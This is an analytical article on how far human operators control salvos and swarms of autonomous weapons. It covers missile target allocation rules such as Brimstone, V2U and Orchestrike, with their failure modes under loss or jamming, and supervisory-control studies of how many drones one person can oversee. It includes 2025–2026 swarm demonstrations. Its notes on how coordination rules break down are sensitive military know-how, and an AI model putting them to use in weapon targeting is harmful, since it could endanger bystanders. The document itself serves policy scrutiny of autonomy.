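In all these cases, time is short for decisions made after launch or after an enemy missile comes into range. A crew of two or four cannot separately guide each of 24 fast missiles during the flight, but the same people may still be able to examine every target carefully beforehand.

A moving column that a patrol has just found is a difficult case. If the column is 6 kilometres from a town and drives towards it at 10 metres a second, it arrives in ten minutes. At ten seconds per vehicle, one person can examine all 24 vehicles in four minutes, and a colleague can check them again in the next four. Two minutes remain for approval, launch and a 20-second flight. This is possible but tight, and it assumes that the camera shows the vehicles clearly. If the patrol finds the column only 2 kilometres from the town, one person does not have time to look at every vehicle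 even once, so the crew must either judge the column as a group or hold their fire.

A careful check before launch is worth more the longer its findings stay true. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), a philosophical study of what such weapons and their users can know, compares the problem with archery. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but the wind may still blow the arrow off course once she has released it. Her control over the result depends on the time between her decision and its effect, and on what can change in that time.

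By that measure, the fast missile has an advantage that the count of decisions per second does not reflect. A vehicle can move 200 metres during the missile's 20-second flight, but 3.6 kilometres during the slow drone's six minutes. The short flight prevents the crew from guiding each missile, but it also leaves less time for a bus to drive into the target area. The slow drone's operator has time to check the targets again during the flight, but he also has more need to, and he can do so only while the link holds.

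## How weapons share out targets

A crew that has checked all 24 vehicles before launch still needs a way to divide them among its 24 missiles. The easiest way is to let each missile pick a target at random. Suppose that every missile then hits what it picked. A given vehicle escapes any one missile with a probability of 23/24, so it escapes all 24 with a probability of (23/24)^24, or about 36 per cent. If N missiles choose at random among M targets, the average number of different targets they hit is

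M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

With 24 missiles and 24 vehicles, about 15 vehicles are hit. About nine survive even though every missile hits a vehicle, because about six vehicles are hit by 15 missiles between them. The crew would have to fire about 75 missiles to expect only one survivor. Real seekers may do worse if they favour the same conspicuous tank.

If 24 missiles each take a different one of 24 vehicles, there are 24! possible arrangements, or about 6 × 10^23. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 20 million years. Mathematicians have had much faster methods of finding the best arrangement since the 1950s, but these need a score for every pairing of a missile with a vehicle. That is 576 scores, and no crew will enter that many by hand. A person can instead specify one arrangement in a few seconds by stating a rule, such as "The northernmost missile takes the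 northernmost tank, the next missile takes the next tank, and so on."

How much the person decides by stating a rule depends on what else he specifies. He may give the weapons a list of particular targets, only a ranking, or only a type of object to look for.

Weapons can share out targets by firing order, by watching one another, or by exchanging data. The table shows how each method can go wrong with four weapons, numbered 1 to 4, and four targets, A to D, in order of importance. The examples are simplified and do not reproduce any product's software.

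| Case | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Firing order: weapon 3 fails to detect B | 1 | 2 | none | 3 and 4 |
| Firing order: defenders shoot down weapon 1 | none | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Watching: weapon 3 loses sight of weapon 2 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 | none |
| Exchanging data: 1 and 2 lose contact with 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | none | none |

### Firing order

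The Economist article *Restraining the robots* reported in 2019 MBDA's claim that Brimstone missiles "self-sort" by firing order. Several aircraft can fire into the same target area, and the rule reduces the chance that two missiles hit the same vehicle. The missiles probably do not communicate with each other, although the article says they "keep tabs on each other". Dstl's *£3.5-million investment for smarter missile systems* reports that a scientist at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, said in 2021 that missiles could communicate with the launch platform but not with each other. Each Brimstone therefore has to work out its share from what it received before launch and what its own seeker detects.

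Each missile gets one target, based on its place in the firing order and a ranking of targets. People set the ranking, the type of target and the area. As near Sebha, they do not list individual vehicles.

Crews can also divide the targets by where they send the missiles. Army Technology describes a salvo that spreads out to cover a large area, and another that flies down a single corridor against vehicles in a line. Missiles that search different strips of ground will seldom find the same tank. The fire-control system can instead allocate missiles individually, which gives people more control over which missile goes to which target but restores some of the work the rule was meant to save.

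Assigning targets by firing order works only if the missiles detect the same vehicles. In the table, smoke might hide B from weapon 3, which would then count D as the third target and attack it along with weapon 4. Losing a missile does more harm. If defenders shoot down weapon 1, the other weapons have no way of finding out, so the most important target survives.

Two aircraft firing together also need to number their missiles in a single sequence. According to Lake, each Tornado fired twelve missiles near Sebha. If each aircraft had numbered its own missiles from one to twelve, every number would have occurred twice, and two missiles would have attacked each of the top twelve targets. There seems to be no public account of how the crews avoided this, or whether they needed to.

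The 2013 sea trial that Army Recognition reported, with three missiles and five boats, is the best public test of the rule, but a weak one. Three missiles that chose at random and always hit would strike three different boats in 12 out of 25 trials. The Brimstones hit the three leading boats, which is better evidence because random choice would produce that result only about once in 20 trials. However, it is strong evidence only if the company had predicted those three boats beforehand.

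### Watching the drone ahead

There is little evidence that Russia's V2U drones attack in an order marked by their wing colours, and the Straits Times names no source for the claim. Much of the public information on groups of V2Us comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered drones. He says that seven V2Us formed a circle before diving on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, and that the colours helped them recognise one another and stay in formation. Recognising another drone is a simpler task than attacking in a set order. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) relays his account and notes that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, which says the drone can search for and select targets by itself, did not address whether the drones work together.

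Later assessments disagree. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes coordinated group activity aided by visual markings. But in July 2026 Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, said that the Russians "have not realised this capability yet". *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Pavlenko's definition of swarming requires AI software that coordinates several drones at once without an operator. A few drones that follow one another's colours may not meet that definition, or the colours may do less than the reports suggest. Pavlenko was also speaking of long-range attacks, in which Russia launches hundreds of drones that fly 200 kilometres and fail to arrive together.

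Paint on the wings would be an odd choice for drones that can communicate by radio, although it has the advantage that an enemy cannot jam it. Long War Journal presumes that V2Us could communicate through their onboard mobile-network or Wi-Fi equipment. According to CSIS, however, the drones that Ukrainian specialists examined lacked the parts needed for operator control. Both may be right, since the Russians appear to have changed the design over time.

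If the drones form a queue, each one needs its own place in the order and a view of the drone ahead. In the table, weapon 3 loses sight of weapon 2, takes up position behind weapon 1 and attacks B. Weapon 4 follows weapon 3 and attacks C. Under the firing-order rule, weapon 4 would have gone to the right target whatever weapon 3 did. Here it repeats the error, and so would any drones behind it. The drones still miss only one target, the least important one.

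A drone that takes over a target after a miss also has to detect the miss. A drone waiting its turn to attack has only seconds to do this, whereas British analysts were still assessing the damage near Sebha a day after the strike. Militarnyi's *Russians Develop Group Deployment System for Supercam Kamikaze Drones* describes another Russian system that is supposed to help by assigning one drone to observe the results. Its software is also meant to distribute tasks and set the order of attack. These claims come from Russian sources, and some of the capabilities are still planned.

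People seem to set little more than the type of target for the V2U. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes drones that scan for matches with pre-loaded images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. But Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) says it is unclear what the developers have trained the drones to attack. Beskrestnov says the seven drones at Velykyi Burluk targeted a cluster of vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market.

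A mistake about the type of target does more harm when weapons share out their targets. Seven drones that each choose at random among seven objects mistaken for targets will hit between four and five of them on average, but they will hit all seven if they divide the objects perfectly among themselves.

### Exchanging data in flight

MBDA's Orchestrike software is meant to deal with missiles that fail to reach their targets. MBDA paid for part of the development, and Dstl contributed £3.5 million through a project it contracted in 2021, according to Aviation Week (2024). MBDA has chosen Spear, a small jet-powered cruise missile, as the first weapon to use the software.

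For the 2024 Farnborough air show, MBDA built a simulated mission in which four missiles attack an air-defence radar, two anti-aircraft missile launchers and a hardened aircraft shelter. Planning software scores the targets by priority before the mission. If defenders shoot down the missile heading for the most important target, perhaps the radar, a missile heading for a less important one takes its place, much as Auterion's drones are meant to do, and the less important target survives.

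Greg Nunn, who speaks for MBDA on these weapons, told FlightGlobal (2024) that the rest of the salvo detects the loss of a missile "through a lack of communications". But a hill or a jammer can also block the signal of a missile that is still flying. In the last row of the table, weapons 3 and 4 no longer receive signals from weapons 1 and 2, treat them as lost and move up to targets A and B. All four weapons are still flying, but they hit only two targets. If jamming cut every link and each missile treated all the others as lost, all four would attack A. A careful designer would provide a fallback, such as keeping the original target when every other missile falls silent at once. The press reports do not show whether MBDA has done so.

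Links between missiles may be poor. *It's Good for Missiles to Talk* (2022), a call for research proposals from DASA, the British defence ministry's innovation agency, notes that missiles usually fly low, where buildings interfere with their signals, and have little time to exchange data. It lists more robust communications and the allocation of targets within a group as areas for research. Dstl (2026) has since tested a common message format in Texas, with messages small enough to get through on weak links. The format can carry target assignments, but a person or software still has to make them.

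Nunn suggested to Airforce Technology (2024) that Orchestrike can reassign a missile as late as about 20 seconds before impact. At ten seconds per decision, a pilot who learned of the changes immediately could check two of them. MBDA nevertheless says that a human stays in the loop. *MBDA Orchestrike to take network-enabled weapons ‘to next level'* (Jennings, 2023) reports the same assurance from Paul Houot, another MBDA manager, who based it on a datalink to the pilot but also said that the intelligence was on the weapon. Strictly, a pilot in the loop would have to approve every change of target, but Nunn's phrase, that the missiles "reallocate themselves", suggests that the pilot does not. In its own release, carried in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA says that the missiles operate only "within the boundaries of operator input", which sounds more like a limit set beforehand than an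 approval given in flight.

### No new targets

The most important of those boundaries is the list of targets. MBDA told Aviation Week that Orchestrike will not seek out new targets. People would then set both the list and the ranking, and the missiles would decide only which of them attacks which target. Four missiles can distribute themselves over four listed targets in 4^4 = 256 ways. The operator does not need to study these combinations, because every hit will be on a target he has selected.

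If the missiles could add targets of their own, he could no longer say this. He would be approving a type of object, as with the V2U, and would have to trust the software to recognise it. A weapon that moves only between targets an operator has selected could still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, but one that adds its own targets probably would not.

MBDA described the limit differently a year earlier. Naval News' *MBDA Orchestrike* (2023) reported that the missiles would change their priorities if they detected new high-value targets in flight, and that they had updated their target list this way in a demonstration. MBDA may have narrowed the concept since then, or the article may have used "new" for targets that planners had listed but not yet located, although that is not the natural reading.

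The evidence for the limit comes from the company's statements and simulations. Janes (2024) reports that MBDA developed the concept through simulation, modelling and experiments at its site in Stevenage. The Farnborough simulator combined the missile's actual software with real datalink hardware, which is better evidence than an animation, but MBDA chose the scenario. According to Houot, the software uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards instead of following written instructions. Engineers find it hard to predict everything such a program will do, but they could still enforce a closed list with a simple separate check that rejects any target not on it. An outside tester could verify that check, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

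Recent news concerns the missile more than the software. *SPEAR 3 flies on F-35B for first time* (Jennings, 2026) reports that an American F-35B carried four Spears during trials earlier that year and that Britain expects to field the combination in the early 2030s. Aviation Week's *MBDA Advances Spear Missile Into Production* (2026) says that low-rate production follows successful flight trials. *MBDA's Spear starting low-rate production in 2026* (Barton, 2026) describes a datalink that lets people redirect a missile or abort its mission, but neither Barton nor Jennings mentions Orchestrike. In 2021 Dstl thought British forces could be using networked missiles within five years, but there is no public sign so far that live Spears have reassigned targets among themselves.

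Even a well-enforced target list limits what missiles hit less reliably when the targets can move. The list can identify an aircraft shelter by its location, but a mobile launcher only by a description, which the seeker has to match again when the missile arrives. If the launcher has left and the seeker mistakes a lorry for it, the missile hits something that was not on the list, even though the software never added a target.

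### A missile meant for an open field

Reassignment can also undo a human judgement when every target is on the list and the seekers make no mistake. Suppose a commander approves attacks on two launchers. One stands in an open field. The other is more important but stands beside a farmhouse, so he accepts only one missile there, and only from the side away from the house. Defenders shoot that missile down. The missile meant for the field then turns towards the farm and arrives from the other side, which the commander had not approved. If the first missile had stopped transmitting but kept flying, two warheads would have gone off beside the house, where he had accepted one.

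The ranking does not prevent this, because it measures only military value and not the risk to bystanders. DASA expects future targets to be surrounded by buildings and trees. The ranking may even increase the risk if an enemy hides its most valuable launchers in villages, because missiles redirected to higher-ranked targets would then fly towards houses.

In *Restraining the robots*, Major Kathleen McKendrick of the British Army says that machines cannot weigh lives against military aims. The article concludes that an army using autonomous weapons must be able to make this judgment before it fires. If the weapons can reassign targets, the army has to consider every attack the reassignment rule could produce, as well as those in the original plan.

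Reassignment can also protect people near the target. Suppose each missile has a 70 per cent chance of getting past the defences. Without reassignment, a commander who wants a 91 per cent chance of hitting the launcher by the farmhouse has to send two missiles from the start, and on average 1.4 of them will arrive. If the second missile goes there only when the first is lost, the chance of a hit stays the same, but the average number of arrivals falls to 0.91. This assumes that the missiles detect every loss correctly and in time to change course.

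The commander could keep most of this benefit by attaching his conditions to the targets. He might allow no more than one missile at the farm, or bar any missile from switching to it. At ten seconds per decision, judging all 576 pairings of 24 missiles with 24 targets would take him 96 minutes, while marking each target as open or closed to reassignment would take four. However, a closed target would survive if the missile assigned to it were lost. MBDA's "boundaries of operator input" could include such restrictions, but the company has mentioned only the limit on new targets.

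## How many weapons one person can supervise

Even a commander who has attached conditions to every target may want someone to watch the weapons in flight and redirect them if something changes. That person can attend to the weapons one at a time. How many he can manage depends on how long he can leave each weapon alone and how much time he must spend on it when he returns.

Researchers working with ground robots turned this into a formula for fan-out, the largest number of vehicles one operator can manage acceptably:

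FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below a preset level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up to that level. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The operator can serve six other drones in those 60 seconds before returning to the first, so the total is NT/IT + 1 = 60/10 + 1 = 7 drones.

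The number of weapons one person can supervise depends heavily on the level of performance that people set. A fire-and-forget missile needs no attention after launch, so by this formula one person could manage a thousand of them. But if the commander wants a 10-second check of every target during a 20-second flight, as in the earlier example, the same person can manage only two of the same missiles. Fan-out can therefore be used to calculate how many weapons a person can handle once someone has decided what that person must do for each, but not to determine how much control is enough.

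### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another and that the operator notices each of them at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 10 seconds, the number falls from 7 to 60/20 + 1 = 4. With a wait of 50 seconds it falls to 2.

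A drone that needs help may have to wait for three reasons. The first is that the operator needs time to remember what the drone was doing, work out what is wrong and send a command. Cummings and Mitchell count this delay as part of interaction time (IT). Their wait time (WT) covers the other two delays, which occur when the drone is queued behind others or when the operator does not know it needs help. The last delay comes from a loss of situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next.

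The formula is rather strict because it treats the time a drone spends waiting as if it used up the operator's time, even when the drone can safely circle for another 10 seconds. If all the drones could tolerate this wait, each would need attention only once every 80 seconds, and the operator could manage eight of them instead of seven. The drop to four makes sense only where waiting does harm. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. For missiles their strictness seems right, because a missile keeps flying towards its target while it waits for the operator.

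Salvos are the hard case because all the weapons need attention at once. Seven patrol drones might also need it at once at first, but the operator would finish with them 10 seconds apart, so their later requests would arrive 10 seconds apart and the queue would disappear. If 24 missiles in a salvo each need 10 seconds at the same moment, the average missile waits 115 seconds and the last one 230, but the flight lasts only 20 seconds, so there is no second round in which the requests could be spread out. Even on a long patrol, something that affects all the drones at once, such as jamming or a convoy scattering, can bring the queue back.

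### Twelve missiles, but not sixteen

The U.S. Navy's Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, was a fire-and-forget weapon until an upgrade let people redirect it in flight. This made the missile more capable but gave people more to do. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, a paper on designing software for this new task, points out that the upgrade required a whole system of human control where none had existed before.

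Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested how many such missiles one person could handle. They had 42 U.S. Navy personnel use a two-screen simulation to redirect 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight to urgent targets. The participants also had secondary tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with the similar decline in air traffic controllers' performance when they handle 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

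In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) take 12 missiles as the limit from this experiment. The experiment tested 12 and 16 missiles but no number in between, so the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 15.

The other main result concerns utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy with tasks. Performance fell off significantly once participants were busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time. It may seem odd that people with almost a third of their time free should be overloaded, but queues explain much of it. If calls for attention arrive at random and each takes the same time to deal with, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

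wait = IT × U/(2 × (1 − U))

where U is the utilisation. With 10 seconds for each call, the waits are as follows.

| Utilisation | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 seconds |
| 70% | 12 seconds |
| 90% | 45 seconds |
| 95% | 95 seconds |

In this calculation, the waits grow at an increasing rate as the operator gets busier, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. An operator therefore needs spare time to keep them short. Tiredness and the effort of switching between tasks would make the waits longer.

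The simple fan-out formula is optimistic by the 70 per cent threshold. If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention out of every 70, the formula allows an operator seven drones, which would keep him busy 100 per cent of the time. With five drones he would be busy 71 per cent of the time, and with four 57 per cent, so the threshold limits him to four.

Utilisation is a crude measure, however. As Cummings and Mitchell note, it does not distinguish between the things that keep an operator busy. Two operators may both be busy 60 per cent of the time, even though one of them has failed to notice that a drone needs help.

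Twelve is a high number for this kind of research, and the participants could reach it because they had little to do for each missile. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and a person only had to decide which of them to send to an urgent target. That task involves assigning missiles more than identifying targets. A Tomahawk flight can also last more than an hour, which leaves time to reconsider. Someone with 20 seconds left to decide whether each target was a tank or a bus might not manage twelve.

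### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew on their own and started with targets and routes. The participant had to change the routes when plans changed, make sure each drone attacked within its time window, and answer questions from a simulated superior officer.

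Only 12 people took part, most of them serving officers or in officer training. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, an easier one with 7 changes of plan and a harder one with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | Help from the computer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the schedule as a table of text |
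| Passive | Shows the schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Adds warnings of busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them |
| Superactive | Arms and fires the weapons itself unless the operator vetoes this within 30 seconds |

Most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one, came from problems that the operators had not noticed. They forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to turn it away. Queues caused much less of the waiting, at least with only four drones.

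Participants using the active version, which offered advice, did badly in the harder session. They became absorbed in clearing the busy periods the computer had flagged and lost track of the drones. The advice did not always improve even the schedule, because moving one attack sometimes created a conflict elsewhere. Several difficult changes of plan then accumulated late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

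When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into the formula, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by 36 per cent with the superactive version and by more with the others, up to 67 per cent. An operator who could manage seven drones without any waiting could manage four after a 36 per cent drop and two after a 67 per cent drop.

So people lost track of things even when they only had to handle exceptions. This matters for any system with a person on the loop, because the operator has to notice a problem before he can veto it. The superactive version also spread its notices out. If 24 weapons announced at the same moment that they would fire in 30 seconds, the operator would have 1.25 seconds for each.

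Every participant supervised exactly four drones, so nobody observed how an operator coped with seven. The percentage drops are differences between two calculations from the same measurements. With three people for each version, one unusually slow or quick participant could change the result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising. They also counted an operator as unaware of a problem if he was doing nothing while a drone needed help, even if he had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

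### What the operator still has to do

In earlier experiments, the limit ranged from 1 to 12 aircraft per operator. In their review, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute much of this variation to what the operator had to do for each aircraft.

| The operator's part | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
| Navigates and runs the mission without help | 1 |
| Has an autopilot for navigation, or automatic alerts | 2 |
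| Approves or chooses among the computer's proposals | 4 to 5 |
| Sets goals for search munitions that share out the work themselves | 8 |
| Keeps aircraft safely apart in air traffic control, with automated help | 11 |
| Redirects missiles that fly themselves | 12 |

In all of these experiments, the vehicles could stay in the air on their own. The number one operator could supervise rose as software took over navigation and then more of the mission. The limit of four or five is the most relevant to requirements for a person in the loop, because those operators generally had to approve what the computer proposed. Even that may be too many. One study in the review weighed fuel, missed targets and delays, and predicted that an operator would do best with two to four drones and significantly worse with more than about five.

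The table makes the evidence look neater than it is. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation after the studies were finished, and none of the studies had been designed for this comparison. All the studies used simulations, and in most of them expert observers judged whether the operator was performing acceptably. The search munitions depended on abilities that no real munition had at the time, such as deciding among themselves which one should attack.

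The studies also conflict on whether an operator should approve each action or only veto the bad ones. One group of researchers found that approval gave better performance and situation awareness with up to four drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, operators who could only veto lost the least capacity. The experiments differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Operators who approve proposals can also start accepting them without checking.

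### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* A swarm of 100 robots is more than eight times the number of missiles in the Tomahawk experiment.

The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021 two teams took small drones and wheeled robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. The robots had to search the town for information, find and secure a high-value target, and deal with simulated enemies and bombs. The enemies and bombs could disable a robot until a simulated medic revived it.

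In the team that Adams and colleagues studied, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a three-dimensional model. Most robots received their first tasks from a plan the team prepared beforehand. The commander started each phase of the plan and then added orders, such as to survey a particular building. Software could choose which robots to send, and the robots found their own way there.

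Only two people served as commander, usually one at a time. Both had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. They were probably much better at using it than an average soldier would be, and two people are too few to show how much operators differ.

Adams and colleagues collected data on twelve shifts. Because of rain, four of them took place in a hotel conference room and used only simulated robots. A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software trained on data from an earlier experiment estimated the commander's workload from these readings. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload.

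Only 377 of the 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, crossed this threshold, although the paper's abstract says they did so "frequently". The overload was concentrated in difficult periods. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates during the first 35 minutes. Later in that shift, one spell of overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds.

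The longest spell, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the commander was trying to issue orders to 30 simulated robots rather than a hundred. The communications network kept failing, and the team had brought in the simulated robots while it dealt with the fault. A large swarm that responds to orders may demand less of a person than a much smaller one that stops responding.

The workload estimates are also less reliable than they appear. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an average produced by a model of someone supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. That average could not capture moments when a commander had too much to look at. Stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload. These errors have opposite effects, and it is not known which is larger.

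The figure of 100 robots also needs qualification, because no commander deployed 100 physical robots alone in any of the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but up to 30 were simulated and the 103 were not all active together. The next day, a single commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, all of them simulated. For the last shift, the team placed 140 physical robots in the launch area, but both commanders worked together.

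The commander was the only person controlling the robots, but other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems in the field and ran the software that passed on the orders. One was responsible for specifying which plans and orders the commander should issue, so the commander did not make all the decisions.

The exercise is still important because the robots had to cope with wind, power lines and each other in a real place, whereas the earlier experiments took place entirely in simulation. The commanders completed missions under these conditions and were well below the overload threshold most of the time.

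### One order for sixty robots

The limit of four or five drones conflicts less with the swarm of a hundred robots than it seems to. People in the earlier experiments made decisions about single drones or missiles, while the commander at Fort Campbell mostly made decisions about groups. The plan for the visitors' day opened with eight orders that together sent out dozens of robots. About half an hour later, the commander issued a single order intended for nearly sixty.

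Fan-out is the number of things an operator can manage at once, and when robots are grouped it applies to the groups. An operator with a fan-out of five can manage a hundred robots in five groups of twenty, as long as each group behaves as a single unit. If an order takes ten seconds to give, the operator can give it to sixty robots together in ten seconds, but would need ten minutes to give it to each robot separately.

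The commanders' comments support this explanation. Both reported that their workload rose when they had to choose individual robots. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone" and said that it left no attention for anything else. One of the two situations that a commander remembered as overload came during an early shift, when the software had been assigning real and simulated drones indiscriminately. The commander had to search the launch area and start only the simulated ones, because a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. So when people's safety depended on individual machines, the commander had to handle them individually again and lost the advantage of the swarm.

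Adding a second commander had mixed results. On the last shift, the two commanders divided the town into east and west. The one whose workload the researchers measured stayed below the overload threshold throughout and felt the work had become easier. The other felt it had become harder, partly because they had to talk more and partly because it was not always clear which of them had caused something near the boundary.

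### A completed mission and a judged target

The commanders at Fort Campbell did not have to identify their targets by sight. The organisers had put printed tags, similar to QR codes, on buildings and boxes around the town. A robot's camera read the tag, and the system looked up in a table whether it stood for an enemy, a civilian, a bomb or something else. The commander then saw the corresponding icon, so identifying a target took no judgement if the camera had read the tag correctly.

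This was a reasonable choice for a programme testing large numbers of robots, but it removed the part of an attack that is hardest to leave to a machine. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes, which might increase the commander's workload. Live video might help the commander to check, but in earlier exercises the team found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network was slow and the robots were often out of contact.

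The missions therefore show that one person can set a large group of robots to work and keep it working, but not that the person looked at each target and decided it was the right one. Suppose a commander orders 24 missiles to attack a column of 23 tanks and a bus. The order takes a few seconds, every missile may hit, and his workload may stay in the normal range. Judged by the number of tanks destroyed, the attack would look nearly perfect even if one of the missiles hit the bus.

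A group order is not careless in itself. If the commander checked the column before launch, it matters little whether he could have supervised 5 missiles or 100 in flight. Without that check, having each person supervise more missiles only lets each person attack more vehicles that nobody has looked at.

### What better software could change

The most recent measurements behind these limits date from 2021, and the experiments with missiles and four drones are well over a decade older. None of the studies tested an assistant built on a language model, which could turn a spoken sentence into orders for a group of drones or summarise what the drones have reported. The fan-out formula gives an idea of what such an assistant would have to achieve.

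In the earlier example, the operator spends 10 seconds on each drone, each drone waits another 10, and he can manage four. An assistant that let him give orders by voice might halve the interaction time to 5 seconds. With the 10-second wait, that would raise the number of drones only from 4 to 5, compared with 7 to 13 if there were no waiting. Faster commands are of limited use to an operator who has not noticed which drone needs one. He may also lose the 5 seconds he saved if he has to check whether the assistant has interpreted his order correctly.

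Helping the operator notice problems looks more promising. *Dynamic Operator Overload*, a study that builds on the fan-out formula, used eye tracking to predict when an operator was about to miss a drone heading into danger. The damage rate was half as high when the software warned operators at those moments. Such warnings address the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. But their active version also drew attention to problems, and its users became so absorbed in the schedule that they lost track of the drones. The difference may be that the eye-tracking system pointed to a drone that needed help now, while the active version pointed to upcoming busy periods.

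Neither kind of help shortens the time a person needs to look at a vehicle and decide whether it is a tank. Software could identify each vehicle first, and an operator could then confirm many more targets per minute, but he would be judging the software's description rather than the vehicle. Researchers could test whether people can judge more targets this way by hiding a few buses among the tanks, letting the software mislabel some of the buses, and counting how many of these errors operators catch as the number of weapons increases.

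## What the operator decides in the swarms of 2025 and 2026

Most of the drone groups that companies and armies showed in 2025 and 2026 are much smaller than the swarm at Fort Campbell, and many have between three and a dozen drones. But some have carried live warheads, and some have been used in combat in Ukraine. Typically one operator gives an order to several drones at once. His control over the attack depends on what he chooses before his last button press and what he can still change afterwards.

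### Three drones and three inflatable tanks

On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator sent three small drones with live warheads at three separate targets. Auterion (2026), whose Nemyx software coordinated the drones, says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of weapons. The software handled navigation, formation flying, the final approach and "deconfliction", which presumably includes keeping two drones from attacking the same target.

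An "objective" could be a particular tank picked on a screen, or an area and a type of vehicle. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* is no clearer, describing the operator as setting "mission parameters". According to The Straits Times, the operator selects a target and the software does the rest. If that is right, selecting the three targets at ten seconds each took him about half a minute. Auterion does not specify whether he authorised the attacks one by one or all together. This hardly matters with three targets, but with thirty it could determine whether anyone had looked at each one.

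The targets were inflatable tanks, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an article by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Dummy tanks on a military range can test whether three drones spread out and hit their targets, but hitting them does not show that a person or software can tell a tank from a bus. Auterion calls the strikes simultaneous, but The Straits Times, describing a video that the Pentagon released, reports that the drones hit their targets in quick succession.

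Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". Three drones are too few to support this well. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation lost track of what was happening with four drones, although they also faced repeated changes of plan, and nobody seems to have changed the plan in Florida.

Auterion has shown larger groups but given less detail about their operators. When Auterion (2025) introduced Nemyx in September 2025, it released a video of a swarm attacking two tank targets at once. That December, Auterion (2025) announced a demonstration in Munich with eight short-range drones and two fixed-wing ones from different manufacturers, "guided by human operators". It did not say how many operators there were, so the number of drones each one handled is unknown.

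### Five points on one tank

Manson watched a later demonstration on a farm in Maryland and described the operator's actions in detail. The operator moved a remote control slightly, and five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. A working British Cold War tank, which Meier had bought online for a little over $100,000, stood at the other end of a sloping maize field.

On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera image and selected five patches on the tank. He flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then steered towards its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The five flew the last 200 metres unaided and hit the side of the tank one after another, according to InternetUA. They carried chalk charges instead of explosives, so the tank survived, though one drone caught fire.

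The operator made one decision about what to attack, then placed five marks to set where on the tank the drones would hit. The drones did not have to recognise a tank. They only had to follow a patch of the image, so the same procedure would have worked on a bus. In that respect the attack resembles a laser-guided shot in which the person marks the target once and then gives up control.

Giving up control matters less when the drones have only a short distance left to fly. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, they would have needed ten seconds for the last stretch, half the flight time of the fast missile in the earlier example. A car could still pull up beside the tank in that time. Manson mentions no way of calling the drones off, but she may not have asked.

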